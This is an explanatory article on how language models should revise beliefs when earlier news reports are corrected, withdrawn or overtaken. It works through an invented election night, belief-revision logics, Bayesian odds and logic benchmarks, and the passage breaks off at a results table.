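# How language models revise beliefs when earlier reports of an event are superseded

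## What it means for a report to be superseded

A report is superseded when a later one corrects, withdraws or overtakes it. This often happens to reports of an event, as when a newspaper corrects its article or the outcome makes a forecast obsolete. The earlier report is still a true record of what somebody published, but it is no longer a guide to the current facts. People ask about the news using chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply. A model that has read both reports has to answer from the later one and work out which of its other conclusions rested on the earlier one. Philosophers and computer scientists studied this problem, called belief revision, for decades before language models existed.

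The following election is invented. The polls close at 20:00.

- 20:10. A forecaster gives candidate A a 97% chance of winning.
- 21:00. Two news outlets report that A has won.
- 22:30. It emerges that both outlets relied on a single count by one news agency, and the agency withdraws that count.
- 23:40. The official count gives the election to candidate B by 312 votes.

Someone following the evening also forms two other beliefs. One is that A will name a cabinet on Monday, which depends on A having won. The other, which does not depend on the result, is that turnout was 61%, a figure the electoral commission published at 20:30 from the polling stations' registers.

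### Four ways a report goes out of date

The 21:00 reports were wrong when the outlets published them, because the votes had already been cast and B had already won. Only what people knew changed between 21:00 and 23:40. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon call this case *revision*, where new information arrives about a world that has not changed. They use *update* for changing beliefs to reflect a change in the world. One of their examples of an update is a database instruction to raise Joe's salary by 5%, where the old figure was correct until the raise.

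The election also includes a small update. The statement that officials were still counting was true at 21:00 but no longer true at 23:40. If B takes office in January, every older article that names the previous office-holder as the current one will go out of date in the same way, and editors will not need to issue corrections.

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, Friedman and Halpern describe revision as deciding which old beliefs to discard, and update as deciding what change in the world led to the new observation. They also thought the usual contrast between a static and a changing world somewhat misleading. Revision requires a statement's truth to stay fixed, even if the world changes, and including the time in the statement is enough to fix it. Moving a block can make "the block is on the table" false without affecting the truth of "at time 0 the block is on the table."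 Once every statement includes its time, much of the difference between revision and update disappears. Similarly, a news report that "at 21:00 officials were still counting" remains true after the count ends, but a model that drops "at 21:00" is left with a false statement.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether the situation has changed or the earlier report was wrong. In *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, a reasoner believes that a bird called Tweety has a broken wing, then receives information that conflicts with this belief. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken. Similarly, suppose one election-night bulletin has A ahead by 4,000 votes and the next has A ahead by 900. Without an explanation in the second bulletin, readers can't tell whether more ballots came in or somebody fixed an error.

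When the agency withdraws its count at 22:30, it takes back evidence that A won without claiming that A didn't win, so this is a case of support withdrawal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* sets out the philosopher John Pollock's terms for this contrast. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe that a conclusion is false, as the official count does for "A has won". An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in the case at hand, as the withdrawal does. Similarly, a thing that looks red is normally red, but someone who learns that all the light in the room is red can no longer rely on how the thing looks, and still has no reason to think it is another colour.

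At 22:45, a careful reader should believe neither that A won nor that B did. Both outlets relied on the same agency's count, so its withdrawal removes the support for both reports. If the forecaster did not use the agency's numbers, the 97% forecast still stands and A remains the favourite, though perhaps a slightly weaker one, since agencies seldom withdraw correct counts.

The forecast goes out of date at 23:40, although nobody has to correct it or take it back. A 97% chance of winning leaves a 3% chance of losing, so one loss does not show that the forecaster was wrong. A critic would have to check whether, over a long run of such forecasts, about 97 in 100 came true. The outcome only makes the forecast no longer useful for judging who won. Any prediction can go out of date in this way, because whoever makes one has to assume that no unknown factor will interfere.

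### Reasoning that can take a conclusion back

In deductive logic, if a set of premises Σ entails a conclusion φ, then Σ together with any further premises Σ′ also entails φ. Logicians call this property monotony. In non-monotonic reasoning, a new premise can remove a conclusion that was justified before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the standard example of a bird called Tweety. From "Tweety is a bird" one concludes that Tweety flies, but one withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, even though Tweety is still a bird. Similarly, one may infer from wet streets that it has rained, then withdraw the inference on remembering that the street cleaners come today and noticing that the roofs are dry.

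At 21:00 on election night, the premise is that two outlets report a win for A, and the conclusion is that A won. At 22:30 a further premise arrives and the conclusion has to be withdrawn, although the first premise is still true because two outlets did report a win for A. A language model given all the articles is in the same position. The older text is still there, so the model has only gained premises, yet it has to draw fewer conclusions. Formal rules of belief change determine which conclusions to withdraw, but one rule is already clear, which is that a hard fact overrides a provisional conclusion when the two conflict.

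### Where a language model can hold an old report

A language model is a network of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the first stage of training, pretraining, as learning to predict the next word from the text before it. As a by-product, the weights come to store much of what the training text reports. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, that model came out on September 1, 2026 with training data that ended in June. Anthropic lists the same month for Claude Fable 5.2. The weights of both models would therefore lack an October election. They could hold several versions of a May election, because the training text may include articles from both 21:00 and 23:40. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this kind of clash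 an intra-memory conflict. She separates static facts, which have one correct version, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which vary with the point of view.

An old report can also sit in the prompt, the text that a user or a system gives the model to work from. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is all the text that a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The windows of Anthropic's current models hold up to a million tokens, and the earlier turns of a conversation normally stay in the window in full. A mechanism called attention determines how much the processing of each token draws on other tokens. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* puts the number of such pairings at n² for n tokens.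 Attention does not erase the old report, so the words "A has won" remain available for as long as they are in the window, and the model has to give more weight to the later line using cues such as dates, order and the word "withdraws".

Systems that need more text than fits in the context window keep an external memory, such as a database of articles or of facts about a user. A retrieval step searches this store and copies what it finds into the prompt, a setup usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search often ranks passages by their similarity to the question, and the 21:00 article may be just as similar to "Who won the election?" as the 23:40 one. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory designs, that a retriever alone does not make a reliable memory, because someone or something must also decide when to update an entry, how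 to settle conflicts and what to delete. Without those decisions, a store can keep returning both articles indefinitely.

The last place is a summary that the model has already written. When a conversation nears the limit of the model's context window, some systems have the model summarise it and then start a new window from the summary, a practice Anthropic calls compaction. Others let the model keep a file of notes, which is a bounded memory if the notes have a limited size and the model rewrites them instead of rereading the full history. Suppose a model writes at 21:30: "A won. Cabinet on Monday. Turnout 61%." These notes omit the times, the outlets and the agency. When the agency withdraws its count an hour later, the model cannot tell from the notes that the first two statements relied on that count and the third came from elsewhere.

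*AI Meets Brain* (2025) uses a slightly different classification, with three kinds of memory (weights, context window and external store). A model's summary can be in the window or in the store, but it needs separate treatment because the original evidence may no longer be there to check. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives working rules for tracing an answer to its origin. If the model still gives the answer reliably with retrieval switched off and no documents supplied, the answer comes from the weights. If the model can use the information only while it is in the window, the answer comes from the context. If the answer depends on passages that a search returned and that the model can cite, it comes from the external store. These categories overlap, because a retrieved document becomes part of the prompt as soon as it arrives.

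Versions can therefore conflict in several ways. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the prompt and the weights, between passages in the prompt, and within the weights.

### What "belief" means for a language model

Whether language models believe anything is in dispute. *Are language models rational?* (2024) offers a short argument that they do. Models seem to know things, such as the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief, one that is true and especially well supported. But the paper also notes that a person can learn something from a model, as from a thermometer, even if the model has no internal state that represents the world. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), wrote that the field still lacked a conceptual foundation for attributing beliefs to models. Tests of revision can go ahead without that foundation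 because they measure something more concrete.

Most studies measure the model's answer, such as whether it writes "A" or "B" when asked who won. An answer is stale if it gives a superseded value or outcome as the current one. Suppose two outlets report a win for A at 21:00, and later reports supersede theirs by midnight. At midnight, "A won" is stale, but "At 21:00 two outlets reported a win for A" is not, because it only describes what was reported at the time.

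Other tests ask the model for a probability, which can change by degrees, whereas an answer can only flip. But the probability a model states may not be the belief that drives its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks this by taking many cases in which the model states the same probability and looking at what it then does. Suppose it states 60% for A in a hundred elections but bets on A in only half of them, and A wins more often in that half. The bets then carry information missing from the stated 60%, so the 60% cannot have been the whole belief behind them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief as a hidden quantity between 0 and 1 that every answer, stated probability and decision reflects with some noise. On their approach, it is useful to speak of a belief to the extent that one such number, inferred from some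 of a model's responses, predicts the others.

Researchers also search a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, for a pattern that tracks which statements the model treats as true. The results may differ from what the model writes. For example, the activations might encode the 23:40 result even though the model answers "A".

Smolin and Wilder distinguish the base model from an instance of it, meaning the model together with the particular text in its context window. If two people question the same model at midnight, one after pasting in a 21:00 article and the other after pasting in the official count, they may get opposite answers from identical weights. Unless the weights themselves are at issue, the belief that has to change belongs to the instance.

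### Two opposite errors

A model shows belief inertia when it keeps a conclusion even though the evidence for it is gone or has been outweighed. Keeping old conclusions is not a fault in itself. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found in the 1960s that a program reasoning about events must presume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Without that presumption, nobody could still rely on the 20:30 turnout figure at midnight.

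Over-retraction is the reverse, where the model drops a conclusion that the remaining evidence still supports. Logicians call a version of this in their own systems the drowning problem. For example, penguins are exceptional birds because they do not fly, and in some logics that exception also blocks the conclusion that they have wings.

For the invented election, the evidence supports these answers as the night goes on:

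| Time | Who won? | Will A name a cabinet on Monday? | Was turnout 61%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:10 | Not known; A is the strong favourite | Probably | Not yet published |
| 21:00 | A, according to two outlets | Very probably | Yes |
| 22:30 | Not known; A is still the favourite | Only if A turns out to have won | Yes |
| 23:40 | B, by 312 votes | No | Yes |

A model that still answers "A won" after 22:30 shows belief inertia. One that answers "B won" at that point has mistaken a withdrawal for a denial, even though B's victory is reported an hour later. One that no longer accepts the 61% turnout figure at 23:40 has over-retracted, provided the figure didn't come from the agency's count. If it did, the agency's withdrawal would undermine it, although B's victory would not, so a model needs to track the source of a conclusion as well as its subject. The question "Who won?" is a poor test by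 itself, because a model that discarded all its earlier conclusions at each correction would answer it correctly at 23:40 but would have lost the turnout figure for no reason.

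## What theories of belief change require

The most influential theory of belief change is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their paper *On the logic of theory change* (1985) studies how to remove a statement from a body of beliefs and how to introduce a new one. AGM consists of postulates, conditions that any reasonable method should meet, and many methods meet them.

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that already contains everything that follows logically from it. Nobody reasons that well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what a person is committed to believing, which is more than the person actually believes. Three operations change K, and the invented election has a case of each:

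- Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing. A reader does this at 20:30 with the turnout figure.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p without adding its opposite. The agency's withdrawal at 22:30 calls for this.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough of the old beliefs to avoid a contradiction. The official count at 23:40 calls for this.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p is the denial of p. To accept that B won, a reader first stops believing that B did not win, then adds the belief that B won.

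### The AGM postulates

Eight postulates govern revision. In the table, Cn(X) is everything that follows from X, "p ∈ K" means that K contains p, "X ⊆ Y" means that Y contains everything in X, and "p ∧ q" means "p and q".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | On election night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The revised beliefs include all their consequences. | A reader who accepts that B won, and that only one candidate can win, accepts that A did not. |
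| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reader believes the new information. | After 23:40 the reader believes that B won. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new information jointly imply. | The turnout figure alone gives the reader no view on who won. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new information conflicts with nothing, the reader drops nothing. | The 21:00 reports leave the turnout figure in place. |
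| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The revised beliefs do not contradict each other. | The reader does not end the night believing that both candidates won. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Wording makes no difference. | "B won and A lost" has the same effect as "A lost and B won". |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together gives no belief that revising by p and then adding q would not give. | One bulletin with the winner and the margin gives nothing that two separate bulletins would not. |
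| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | The converse holds too, if q is compatible with the beliefs after p. | The two bulletins give nothing that the single one would not. |

The postulates are based on minimal change, the idea that one should give up a belief only when forced to, and then give up as little as possible. But logic often doesn't determine which belief to give up. Suppose that a reader believes at 21:00 that the agency reported a win for A and that the agency's counts are always right. After the official count, the reader must drop one of these beliefs, and dropping either one restores consistency.

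AGM decides which beliefs to give up by entrenchment, a ranking of how reluctant a person should be to give up each belief. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by their value in explanation and inquiry, so that a law of nature generally ranks above a single fact. On election night the ranking is reversed, because the reader has seen the agency's report and so has to give up the generalisation about its counts.

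Entrenchment also determines which other beliefs survive a contraction. When someone gives up p, they keep another belief q exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p alone. (The rule does not apply when p is a logical truth, which nobody can give up.) Suppose p is "A won". The registers would still support "A won or turnout was 61%" if A's win came into doubt, so it is more entrenched than "A won" and the belief about turnout stays. Only A's win supports "A won or A will name a cabinet on Monday", so the belief about the cabinet goes.

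However, the postulates do not guarantee minimal change. The Encyclopedia describes a method that satisfies them all but keeps only the new information and its consequences whenever that information conflicts with K. A reader who followed it would learn at 23:40 that B won and forget the turnout figure, which is the most extreme form of over-retraction. To prevent this, Rohit Parikh and others added relevance conditions, which protect beliefs unconnected with the new information.

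### When the world has changed

Katsuno and Mendelzon's *update*, which applies when the world has changed, can lead to a different conclusion than revision does, given the same sentence.

Suppose that exactly one of two bridges, north and south, is closed this morning. A driver who learns that the north bridge is the closed one can infer that the south bridge is open. Now suppose instead that the driver learns only that the police made sure at noon that the north bridge was closed, whatever its state before. The driver has to carry each of the two original possibilities forward separately:

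| This morning | The driver learns that north was the closed one | The police close north at noon |
|---|---|---|
| North closed, south open | Still possible | North closed, south open |
| North open, south closed | Ruled out | Both closed |

After the police action, the driver doesn't know whether the south bridge is open. But in everyday English, "the north bridge has just been closed" usually implies that it was open until then. If so, the south bridge was the one already closed, and both are closed now, so a driver who treats the news as a revision would set off for a closed bridge.

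The case violates Vacuity, one of the AGM postulates. "The north bridge is closed" contradicts nothing the driver believed, so Vacuity requires the driver to keep "exactly one bridge is closed" and infer that the south bridge is open. That is why Katsuno and Mendelzon concluded, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, that the AGM postulates need drastic changes before they can describe update. One of their postulates states the procedure in the table. If μ₁ and μ₂ are two possible situations and ⋄ stands for update, then (μ₁ or μ₂) ⋄ p is equivalent to (μ₁ ⋄ p) or (μ₂ ⋄ p). Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, point out that this rule is inconsistent with AGM, so no single operation can satisfy both sets of postulates.

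The puzzle disappears if each statement includes a time. "The north bridge is closed this morning" and "exactly one bridge is closed this morning" together imply that the south bridge is open this morning. If the first statement is instead "the north bridge is closed at noon", that conclusion doesn't follow.

Choosing the wrong operation leads to false beliefs about the past even when the answer about the present is right. Friedman and Halpern show that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update always treats surprising news as the result of a recent change. If a database places a table in office 1 and a new entry places it in office 2, update implies that somebody moved the table. Applying update to the official count would imply that A was the winner until 23:40 and B afterwards. The opposite mistake is to treat B's taking office in January as a revision, which would mean that every older article about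 the previous office-holder was wrong when it was published.

### Several reports in a row

Superseded reports always come in sequences, but AGM places few constraints on sequences of changes. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, found that AGM's postulates allow improper responses to a series of observations because they do too little to preserve conditional beliefs, such as "if B turns out to have won, turnout was still 61%". The paper adds four postulates. Below, p is the earlier report and q is the later one.

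- C1: if q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Hearing "B won" and then "B won by 312 votes" has the same result as hearing only the second.
- C2: if q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Hearing "A won" and then "B won" has the same result as hearing only "B won".
- C3: if K ∗ q contains p, so does (K ∗ p) ∗ q. If news of A's victory speech would by itself convince a reader that A won, it must not have the opposite effect on a reader who already heard that A won.
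- C4: if K ∗ q does not contain ¬p, neither does (K ∗ p) ∗ q. If news of a recount would not by itself make a reader deny A's win, it must not do so after a report that A won.

All four requirements express one idea about how a person ranks possible situations by plausibility. Learning p can raise the situations where p is true relative to those where p is false, but it should not change the order within either group.

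C2 bears most directly on superseded reports, since it requires that the contradicted report have no effect on the reader's final beliefs. This is sometimes too strong. Suppose a 21:00 article reports both that A won and that a storm closed three polling stations. If the whole article is treated as one statement, p, then "B won" implies that p is false, and under C2 the reader must also give up the belief about the storm, unless some other belief supports it. Splitting the article into separate statements before revising avoids the problem.

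The four postulates also allow some methods that retract too much. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, then notices that it is red. An expert says it is a mammal. Craig Boutilier's method of revision, which changes the plausibility ranking as little as possible, satisfies C1 to C4, yet it drops the belief that the animal is red. The method cancels the contradicted report and everything learned after it. On election night, the turnout figure would survive because it came out at 20:30, before the reports of A's win. If the commission had published it at 21:30, Boutilier's method would drop it at 23:40, although the turnout figure is unrelated to the report of who won.

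Another problem, which Freund and Lehmann found, is that C2 contradicts AGM if K is only a set of sentences. In their proof, revising any K by a contradiction produces the set of all sentences. Under C2, revising that set by a logical truth must then give back the original K, whichever K it was. This is impossible, because revising the same set by the same sentence can give only one result. The conflict disappears if the postulates apply to a richer state that also records how plausible the person finds each alternative, as they do in the 1997 version. The notes from the first section, "A won. Cabinet on Monday. Turnout 61%", are only a set of sentences. Two readers could write identical notes but hold the three beliefs with different firmness, and so rightly revise them in different ways.

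No set of rules for sequences of revisions has won general acceptance. In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) described Darwiche and Pearl's approach as still dominant despite its well-documented shortcomings, and proved that it conflicts with Parikh's condition of relevance.

### Keeping a record of reasons

The most disputed postulate for contraction is Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, under which anyone who gives up p and later accepts it again regains all their original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child at all. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader would again believe in both the son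 and the daughter, even though their only source is a novel. Similarly, if the agency's count had A winning by 5,000 votes, a reader who at 22:30 stopped believing that A had won, and later learned from officials that A did win, would under Recovery also believe in the 5,000-vote margin again.

The problem comes from treating every sentence in K alike. An alternative is to store only a belief base, the statements that a person holds independently, and derive the rest from it. A derived belief is then dropped as soon as it loses its support. In the Encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's belief about Ms Smith rests on a rule that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the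 party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote in favour, but Bob now expects her not to. Both revise correctly, although they would have given the same answers before the news.

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 keeps a record of reasons inside a computer program. Each statement has a list of justifications. A justification names other statements that the program must currently accept and, in some cases, statements that it must not accept. The program accepts a statement as long as at least one of its justifications holds, and statements may not support each other in a circle. For the election, the records could look like this:

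- "A won" has two justifications, one for each outlet. Each requires that the outlet reported a win for A and that the agency's count stands, and that no official count contradicts it.
- "A will name a cabinet on Monday" requires "A won".
- "Turnout was 61%" requires that the commission published the figure from the registers.

When the agency withdraws its count, both justifications for A's win fail, even though they seemed to come from two sources. The program then drops its belief about the cabinet but keeps the turnout figure. It does not conclude that B won, because nothing supports that. It keeps the rejected statements and their justifications, so if the agency reinstated its count, the program would accept A's win again without rederiving it.

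In the more recent logic of *Revisable Justified Belief*, Baltag, Renne and Smets (2015) attach to each belief a term that shows, step by step, how a person would derive it after a given revision. They prove that the theorems of this system correspond exactly to those of an earlier logic of conditional belief without reasons, so adding the reasons doesn't change which beliefs the logic counts as rational.

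A language model that reads the night's articles has to reconstruct such a record from phrases like "according to the agency". Articles that copy a report sometimes leave these phrases out.

### Whether to believe the latest report

Success requires the reader always to accept the new information. Freund and Lehmann list this among AGM's basic assumptions, along with an unchanging world, and call it plainly wrong for some situations. If an anonymous account posts at 22:40 that B won by a landslide, the reader should not revise their beliefs. The latest article can also be the least reliable, as when a website republishes the withdrawn count at midnight.

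In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern criticize researchers for writing down attractive postulates without saying what situation the postulates describe. They argue that researchers should first specify what a person's state of mind includes besides a list of beliefs, and whether the person knows each new observation to be true or merely believes it. They apply this criticism to two postulates that others had called beyond controversy.

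The Success postulate requires a person to believe any new information they receive. Suppose a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones drops a textbook and a much lighter novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. She will probably not give up her theory after a single trial, and it is not clear that she should. Another postulate holds that learning something one already believes changes nothing. Suppose a reader trusts both an exit poll and a vote count, but trusts the count more. On learning that at least one of them is wrong, the reader drops the poll. If the reader had first received firm confirmation of the poll, the reader would drop the count instead. The confirmation changes what the reader would give up later, even though it adds no new belief.

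If a theory assumes that people know their observations to be true, nobody can observe "A won" and later observe "A did not win", so the theory cannot represent a superseded report. Friedman and Halpern solve this by separating what an instrument shows from the state of the world. On election night, the reader then observes only that the outlets, the agency and the officials made their statements, and infers who won from those observations.

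The alternative is to weigh new information against old beliefs. The Encyclopedia describes several versions of this approach. In one, the reader accepts a report only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences. In another, the reader adds the report to a belief base, then restores consistency by dropping either the report or the beliefs that conflict with it. Each version requires judging how far to trust the source, and probabilities can express that judgement.

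### The election in odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to change a probability given new evidence. It is simplest in odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if A won than if B won. The forecast of 97% gives A odds of 97:3. If the agency would publish a win for A in 80% of the cases where A won and in 4% of those where B won, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the new odds are 1,940:3.

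Two outlets carried the call, but both copied the agency, so the second outlet's report should not change the odds. Once the agency had published, that outlet would have reported a win for A whoever had won, which gives its report a likelihood ratio of 1. Multiplying by 20 twice would be right if each outlet had counted the votes for itself.

| | Odds, A to B | Probability that A won |
|---|---|---|
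| Forecast | 97:3 | 97% |
| Agency's call, counted once | 1,940:3 | 99.8% |
| Agency's call, counted twice by mistake | 38,800:3 | 99.99% |
| After the withdrawal | 97:3 | 97% |
| Official count, with the call properly removed | 97:30,000 | 0.3% |
| Official count, with the call still counted once | 1,940:30,000 | 6% |
| Official count, with the call still counted twice | 38,800:30,000 | 56% |

The withdrawal removes the factor of 20 and returns the odds to 97:3. They do not fall to even or to zero, because the forecast did not depend on the agency. This assumes that the agency was equally likely to publish and then withdraw a call for A whoever had won, as it might be if a clerk had released the figures too early. If it was twice as likely to do so when B had won, the withdrawal is itself evidence against A, and the odds become 97:6, or about 94%. Friedman and Halpern note that AGM cannot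 represent such side information. AGM assumes that people learn only that the content of an observation is true, whereas someone trekking in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston has probably also learned that Nepal has cable television.

The official count is 10,000 times more likely if B won, so it multiplies the odds for B by 10,000. A reader who properly removed the agency's call is left with a 0.3% chance that A won. A reader who still counts the call twice gives A 56%, and so still thinks A probably won. Both readers may do the arithmetic correctly at 23:40, because the second reader made the error at 21:00. Nobody can correct that error from the final number alone. To remove the call, a reader has to know that the 99.99% includes the agency's factor of 20 twice.

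Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a reader who sees the official count first and the forecast last should also arrive at 0.3%, provided that the reports are labeled with their times and sources.

This method can reverse a belief held at 99.99%, but never one held at 100%. In odds, certainty that A won is 1:0, and multiplying the zero by 10,000 still gives zero. Under the general rule, the probability of any statement x after learning s is P(s and x) divided by P(s). If P(A won) is 1, then P(B won, and the official count says so) is 0, and dividing it by the probability of the official count still gives 0. Learning for certain that B won would then require dividing by zero, so the rule gives no answer. A reader can therefore use this rule to recover from the 21:00 reports if they recorded as certain only that two outlets reported a win for A, but not if they recorded "A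 won" itself as certain.

AGM can handle the reversal because it lets people give up beliefs they fully accepted, but it has no measure of how strong the evidence has to be. A simple way to connect the two approaches is to count a statement as believed when its probability exceeds a threshold, say 95%. The Encyclopedia points out that two statements can then each have a probability of 96% while the probability that both are true is only 94%, so a person would believe each statement but not the two together. A model that answers "yes" to each of two questions and "not sure" when asked whether both are true may therefore be reasoning correctly.

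### Whether a model has beliefs to revise

All these theories assume someone who has one set of beliefs and tries to make them accurate. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) question whether language models fit this description. They write about model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question, but most of their objections also apply when the correction is given in the prompt.

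One objection is that a model may resemble a simulator of many authors more than a single author. It learned from text by people who disagreed, and its output may reflect whichever views suit the passage it is continuing. A correction might then change the beliefs of one simulated author and leave the others as they were. On this view, a model that continues a 21:00 article with "A won" has made no mistake, because the article's writer would have continued it the same way. A related objection compares models to databases. A database has no aim of its own to be consistent, and if two of its entries conflict, the people who entered them are at fault.

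The main reply is that besides training models to imitate text, developers train them on human ratings of their answers, which rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent. Hofweber, one of the paper's authors, and others argued in a separate 2024 work that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues accept that it might be, but add that nobody knows how far such training goes. When a correction fails to carry over to related questions, the cause could be the editing method, a general inability to stay consistent, or that the model is still imitating its training text.

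Smolin and Wilder distinguish between a model and an instance of it. For reports in a prompt, a test can therefore look for one set of beliefs within a single conversation without assuming that the model has one across all conversations. People who ask who won also need the current answer whether or not the model believes it, so the theories can be used to judge the model's answers, much as arithmetic is used to judge a pocket calculator's.

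Hase and colleagues also doubt that models ever learned to revise. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, and the ratings used in training come from a fixed set of labels, so neither stage requires a model to take in new facts over time. They also mention a contrary finding, that during further training models sometimes rely more on sources that proved informative. The doubt is strongest for edits to the weights. Pretraining text does include corrections, retractions and news stories that develop over several days, and a model can better predict the next word in them if it has some grasp of what a correction changes. Experiments such as Hase and colleagues' comparison of an edited model with exact Bayesian answers can test whether that is enough.

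Their remaining objections concern measurement. A model can express 80% confidence either by giving the answer "A" a probability of 80% or by always writing "A, I am 80% sure". A test that measures only one of these may miss a change in the other. The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs, so two readers who disagree about how often agencies withdraw correct counts should reach different probabilities at 22:30 without either being wrong. Many tests also present a new fact without a source or context, so it is unclear whether the model should accept or resist it.

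### What a fair test must check

- Did the model hold the old belief before the correction, and on what grounds?
- Do the reports include the times and sources needed to tell a correction, a withdrawal and a change in the world apart?
- Does the model drop the conclusions that depended on the superseded report and keep those that did not?
- After a withdrawal, can the model answer "not known", and does it avoid asserting the opposite?
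- Does it count copies of one report as one piece of evidence?
- Does it reject a later report when the source is poor?
- Does it give the same answer when the reports come in a different order or in different words, and when the superseded report is missing altogether?
- If the test asks for probabilities, do they start from a known value and move by about as much as the evidence warrants?

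## Logic tests of which conclusions models drop and keep

In a logic puzzle, the author can work out in advance exactly which conclusions should survive a change in the evidence. That makes it much easier to tell belief inertia from over-retraction than with real news. In most of the tests, the model reads some premises and answers a question, then the tester adds, contradicts or withdraws a premise and asks the question again.

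### Belief-R and its trade-off

Belief-R, a test from 2024, borrows from an experiment on human reasoning that Ruth Byrne published in 1989. Suppose people are told that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. They readily conclude that she will study late. Most withdraw that conclusion when they are also told that she will study late if the library stays open, because the library might close. Most keep it when they are told instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, because the textbooks are just another reason to go.

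*Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) uses this design in 1,744 questions with three premises each. GPT-4 models wrote the premises from a collection of everyday causes and effects. Five people judged what each extra premise implied, and the researchers kept only the cases where at least four agreed. The answer should change to "she may or may not" in 1,074 questions and stay the same in the other 670.

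The larger models did well when they saw only the first two premises. The third premise caused trouble. These are the scores of four large models that had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning:

| Model | Right when the answer should change | Right when it should stay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7% | 82.7% | 51.2% |
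| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |

A program that always repeated its first answer would score 0% on questions where it should revise its conclusion and 100% on questions where it should keep it, for an average of 50%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average of the eight large models, only slightly above 50%. Mixtral revised more often than GPT-4 Turbo when it should, but it also dropped far more conclusions that it should have kept. Wilie and colleagues found that models that did well on one kind of question tended to do badly on the other. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, or for a plan first, raised the average by only about one point.

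Developers have since replaced all these models. The low scores in the first column may also be partly due to the question's wording, which asks what *necessarily* follows. In deductive logic, an extra premise can never remove a conclusion, so a model that still answers "she will study late" is right by that standard. To give the expected answer, a model has to guess why anyone would mention the library's opening hours. Readers of news have to make such guesses too, but a model that fails to make one has not necessarily failed to revise a belief.

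### Tests that add contrary evidence or remove support

Later benchmarks rely less on hints. In *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona (2025) add or remove a few facts and rules at each turn of a conversation, and the model has to reassess its conclusion each time. They found that the models of the time often failed to stay logically consistent as the premises changed.

In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) makes one small edit to an existing logic problem and asks the same question before and after the edit. In an invented example, the premises "Rex is a dog" and "all dogs bark" imply that Rex barks. Deleting "Rex is a dog" removes the support for that conclusion, so the correct answer becomes "uncertain". Adding "Rex is brown" should not change the answer. Other edits add a premise that supports a conclusion or a fact that defeats one.

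Dhanda measures inertia as the share of problems on which a model keeps its old answer, counting only problems that the model got right at first and whose answer should change. The over-flip rate is the share of problems on which a model drops a right answer after an edit that should make no difference.

| Model | Problems | Right before the edit | Right after it | Inertia | Over-flip | Answers "uncertain" after it |
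|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
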